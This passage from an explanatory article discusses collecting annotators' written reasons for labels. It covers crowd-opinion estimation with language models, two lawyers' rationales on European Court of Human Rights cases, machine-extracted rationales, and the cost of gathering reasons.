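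They also warn that a stable pattern does not prove that several answers are valid. Two annotators may agree because they use the same faulty shortcut or learned from the same examples. In an expert panel, specialists might form one group and novices another, and the groups would then differ in knowledge rather than outlook.

### Estimating opinion from a few reasons

*Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the same reasons to estimate how a much larger group would answer. It covered 341 of the sentence pairs, each with four reasons. The researchers gave a language model each pair as a multiple-choice question, along with the annotators' reasons, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They averaged these probabilities over different orders of the options, because models tend to favour whichever comes first. They then compared the estimates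 with the labels of 100 crowd workers.

The table shows how far each estimate was from the crowd's answers. A distance of 30% means that 30% of the answers would have to move to another label for the two distributions to match.

| Estimate | Distance from the crowd |
|---|---|
| Original dataset's single label | 43.5% |
| One-third for each label | 35.0% |
| Four annotators' labels | 29.6% |
| Mixtral, sentences only | 34.2% |
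| Mixtral, with labels and reasons | 23.2% |
| Llama 3, sentences only | 26.0% |
| Llama 3, with labels and reasons | 24.5% |

Labels and reasons together clearly helped Mixtral, but Llama 3 improved by only 1.5 points. When the researchers supplied the reasons without stating the labels, Mixtral's distance fell to 29.0% and Llama 3's to 25.8%. The main comparison did not include labels alone, so it does not show how much the reasons added.

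A follow-up suggests that most of the improvement came from the labels. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) had language models write reasons for labels that people had chosen. The distance between GPT-4o's estimate and the crowd was 28.9% with no help, 22.3% with people's labels and reasons, and 22.6% with people's labels and its own reasons. The distance was 27.5% when GPT-4o received one model-written reason for every possible label, which gave it no information about what people had chosen.

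The researchers also trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on the estimated distributions and tested it on other sentence pairs. Its F1 score was 0.607 with five people's plain labels. The score rose to 0.645 when Llama 3 wrote reasons for those labels and estimated the distribution from them, close to the 0.653 that RoBERTa achieved when trained on 100 crowd labels per pair. A developer who only wants to estimate the spread of opinion may therefore not need to pay people to write reasons. But finding mistakes still requires the annotators' own reasons, because a model asked to justify a label will usually produce something plausible even if the annotator clicked the wrong button.

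All these studies used short sentences in everyday language, which any fluent reader can judge. For the same methods to work with experts, colleagues would have to know enough to judge each other's reasons, and in a narrow specialty only two or three people may. In a group that small, people might recognise one another even with names hidden, and a senior consultant may be less willing than a student to reject an earlier judgment. One sentence would also have to contain enough of the argument to check, which is doubtful for a treatment decision that depends on ten findings. If a language model were used to estimate a profession's spread of opinion, its estimate would have to match how the profession divides. Testing this would take labels from many specialists on the same cases, which expert projects can rarely afford.

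### Two human-rights lawyers

*From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) collected rationales from two experts. Its dataset, RaVE, covers cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether a state has violated articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. One annotator had been a case lawyer at the court, and the other was a visiting law professor who had trained there for three months.

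The lawyers refined the instructions on ten cases, then annotated 40 others. Applicants often allege violations of several articles, so the 40 cases produced 76 case-article pairs. For each pair, the lawyers read the court's statement of the facts, predicted whether the court had found a violation, and marked the passages that made their prediction more likely. These annotations were more specific than those in earlier legal datasets, in which one expert marked passages to support a known outcome, often for several articles at once.

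Xu and colleagues calculated kappa from whether each lawyer had marked each word, ignoring common words such as "the". The average over the 76 pairs was 0.24, with a range from −0.03 to 0.56. The facts averaged 2,764 words, of which one lawyer marked 485 on average and the other 373. At those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 means the lawyers marked only about 150 of the same words, compared with about 65 by chance. The difference in length between their selections explains little of the disagreement, because kappa would still be 0.85 if every word in the shorter selection were also in the longer one.

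Word-by-word agreement is a strict measure. If one lawyer marks a 30-word sentence and the other marks only the 10 words in it that matter, they agree on the fact but not on 20 of the words. Court documents also repeat facts, so the lawyers could mark the same fact in different places. They were supposed to mark most repeated facts only once, usually at the first mention, but they had to recognise the repetition to do so. The 0.24 therefore probably understates how far they agreed about the facts that mattered.

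The researchers worked with the lawyers to list possible causes of the disagreement, then chose measurable features to represent several of them. They compared kappa between pairs with and without each feature.

| Feature of the case or pair | Agreement on marked words |
|---|---|
| Article 6, the right to a fair trial | Lower |
| Allegation missing from the court's database entry | Lower |
| More paragraphs of facts | Lower |
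| Judges divided on the outcome | Higher |
| Lawyers predicted different outcomes | Higher |
| Court had selected it as a key case | No clear difference |
| Only one lawyer knew the case | No clear difference |

Article 6 has many parts, and the lawyers were not sure which one the applicant had invoked. The database tends to leave out subsidiary allegations, so the researchers recovered these from the judgments and showed them to the lawyers without marking them as subsidiary. Average kappa was between about 0.09 and 0.15 for both kinds of pair, compared with 0.26 to 0.28 for the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came mainly from an underspecified legal context, and the lawyers' comments support this.

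The evidence suggests this explanation but does not prove it. The researchers did not test it directly by specifying the part of Article 6 and asking the lawyers to mark the same cases again. Subsidiary allegations may also have fewer relevant facts, and kappa tends to be low when marks are rare. Kappa is automatically zero when one lawyer marks nothing and the other marks something, which happened in three pairs.

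The higher agreement when the lawyers predicted different outcomes is surprising, and in one place the paper describes the coding the other way round, with 1 for matching predictions. The averages suggest that this description is mistaken. Kappa was 0.34 for pairs coded 1 and about 0.23 for the others, so an overall average of 0.24 means that only about a dozen pairs were coded 1. If those were the pairs with matching predictions, two specialists would have predicted opposite outcomes in over 80% of pairs, which is hard to believe. More likely, they differed on about a dozen outcomes and agreed unusually well on the relevant passages in those pairs. The lawyers suggested that they had picked out the same facts but interpreted them differently, a kind of disagreement that marked passages cannot show.

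### Two labels, two questions

Written reasons can resolve an apparent conflict between experts. Suppose a woman sues over the sale of a flat, waits nine years for a judgment, and complains to the European Court of Human Rights. A dataset developer asks two lawyers whether the state violated Article 6.

The first lawyer answers "violation" and writes, "Nine years is far too long for a simple dispute about a sale." The second answers "no violation" and writes, "She had a lawyer, called her witnesses and received a reasoned judgment." The first reason is about whether the case ended within a reasonable time and the second is about whether the hearing was fair, so they don't contradict each other. The developer therefore splits the question and asks both lawyers again.

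| Question | First lawyer | Second lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the state violate Article 6? | Yes | No |
| Was the hearing fair? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the case end within a reasonable time? | No | No |

The lawyers agree on both parts. Article 6 guarantees both a fair hearing and a judgment within a reasonable time, so the label for the whole article should be "violation". A soft label of 50% would have recorded a dispute that didn't exist. A third lawyer might have broken the tie either way, depending on which question they had in mind.

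If the second lawyer had instead written, "Nine years was acceptable, because the defendant's illness caused most of the delay," both lawyers would be answering the same question but disagreeing about how much delay a state is responsible for. Splitting the question would not resolve that disagreement.

### Passages extracted by a machine

Reasons extracted from a trained model may be a poor substitute for reasons collected from experts. In the RaVE study, models that predicted violations relied on quite different words from the lawyers, with an average kappa of about 0.12 with one lawyer and 0.10 with the other. Adding the text of the relevant article raised the models' micro-F1, a measure of accuracy, from about 66% to 74%, but barely changed their agreement with the lawyers. A model can therefore get better at predicting the court's decision without basing its predictions on the facts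 that lawyers consider relevant.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, had a legal expert judge such extracted passages directly. They trained a model to predict whether the court had found a violation (F1 score 0.77), then used two techniques to find the text behind its predictions. MaRC searches for a short selection of text that preserves the prediction on its own and weakens it when removed. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

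For ten cases, the expert saw only the extracted passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". Yet MaRC scored best of all the methods tested on automatic measures of how well the passages accounted for the model's prediction, so passages can score well on these measures without giving a lawyer any reason to accept the prediction.

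The title refers to legal experts, but these verdicts come from one person and ten cases. Four experts had earlier judged individual passages from five other cases, and the majority found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. The extraction settings may also explain some of the failure. Namazov and colleagues limited ISR's basic passages to 2.5% of a document and let them start or stop mid-sentence, so the model may have used more sensible information than the fragments suggest. They also had a second expert mark passages in the same ten cases, and this expert chose whole paragraphs or substantial parts of them, which were far more informative but also easy to recognise as human work.

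The extracted passages show what influenced the model, not why an expert chose a label, so a developer who wants the expert's reason needs the expert to record it.

### A record of standards

A written reason can show which standard an expert applied if it is specific enough. Suppose a clinician labels 300 files, refers every patient whose risk of serious illness exceeds 10%, and records a risk estimate for each. The hospital later decides to refer only patients whose risk exceeds 20%. If 45 of the estimates fall between 10% and 20%, the developer can change those 45 labels without anyone rereading the files. If the clinician had written only "significant risk", someone would have to review every referral.

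The most useful record therefore separates the expert's estimate from the threshold and gives the threshold's source, such as a published guideline, a hospital policy or the expert's own judgment. General statements about an expert's outlook are less useful. The interviews with the three psychiatrists after the ratings revealed their broad outlooks, but could not show which consideration had decided a particular score.

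A record also makes it easier to find labels that don't follow the stated standard. If the clinician estimated a risk of 6% but still chose "refer", either the label is a slip or something other than the threshold affected the decision.

### Made-up reasons, dominant experts and cost

Experts may choose a label by intuition and make up a reason afterwards. Asking for the reason at the time of labelling, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, keeps experts from forgetting their reasons but doesn't stop them from making them up. A developer can test a reason by changing the fact it cites. If the first lawyer still sees a violation when the delay is changed from nine years to two, the label did not depend on the nine-year delay. A made-up reason can still expose a mistake, because colleagues can judge whether it supports the label. But it is a much less suitable record of the expert's standard,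 and it can teach a model to rely on the wrong feature.

Experts can also agree on a label for different reasons, as Bell and Cole did when they both advised against raising the minimum wage. Xu and colleagues point out that experts can mark the same words for different reasons too, and suggest written explanations as a possible remedy. This supports collecting reasons, since the labels alone would not show the disagreement.

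The most articulate expert may also have too much influence, because a well-written reason could persuade others just as a good speaker can in a discussion. In the reanalysis by Chew and colleagues, however, who wrote a reason made very little difference to whether others accepted it. The typical probability of acceptance was 89% for an author one standard deviation below average and 92% for one equally far above it. The four annotators had similar backgrounds and wrote anonymous single sentences, so the result may not apply to a professor and a junior lawyer who write at length. Experts who write or mark more can also have more influence on training. If every marked phrase produces its own altered copy of the case, an expert who marks ten phrases has twice as much influence as one who marks five. The developer can prevent this by giving each expert's marks the same total weight.

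Time spent on reasons could instead go to collecting more labels. In the earlier example, 300 plain yes-or-no labels with an error rate of 20% were worth 108 clean ones. If giving a reason doubles the work, the same effort yields only 150 labels, and their error rate would have to fall below 8% for them to be worth as much. Checking the reasons takes more time still. In the VariErr study, each annotator spent about 26 hours on the labels and reasons and another 15 on judging them. For short, easy cases with accepted answers, collecting more labels will often be the better use of time.

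Reasons add relatively little time when cases are long, because most of the work is reading. At 240 words a minute, the facts of an average RaVE case take about 11½ minutes to read. If writing a one-sentence reason takes another minute, experts can give about 276 labels with reasons in the time they would take to give 300 plain labels. The reasons then have to make each label only about 9% more valuable to justify the extra time. Reasons can also reveal why experts disagree, which extra labels may not. In the Article 6 example, ten more lawyers might have divided evenly between "violation" and "no violation", and the developer would still not have known that they were answering two different questions.
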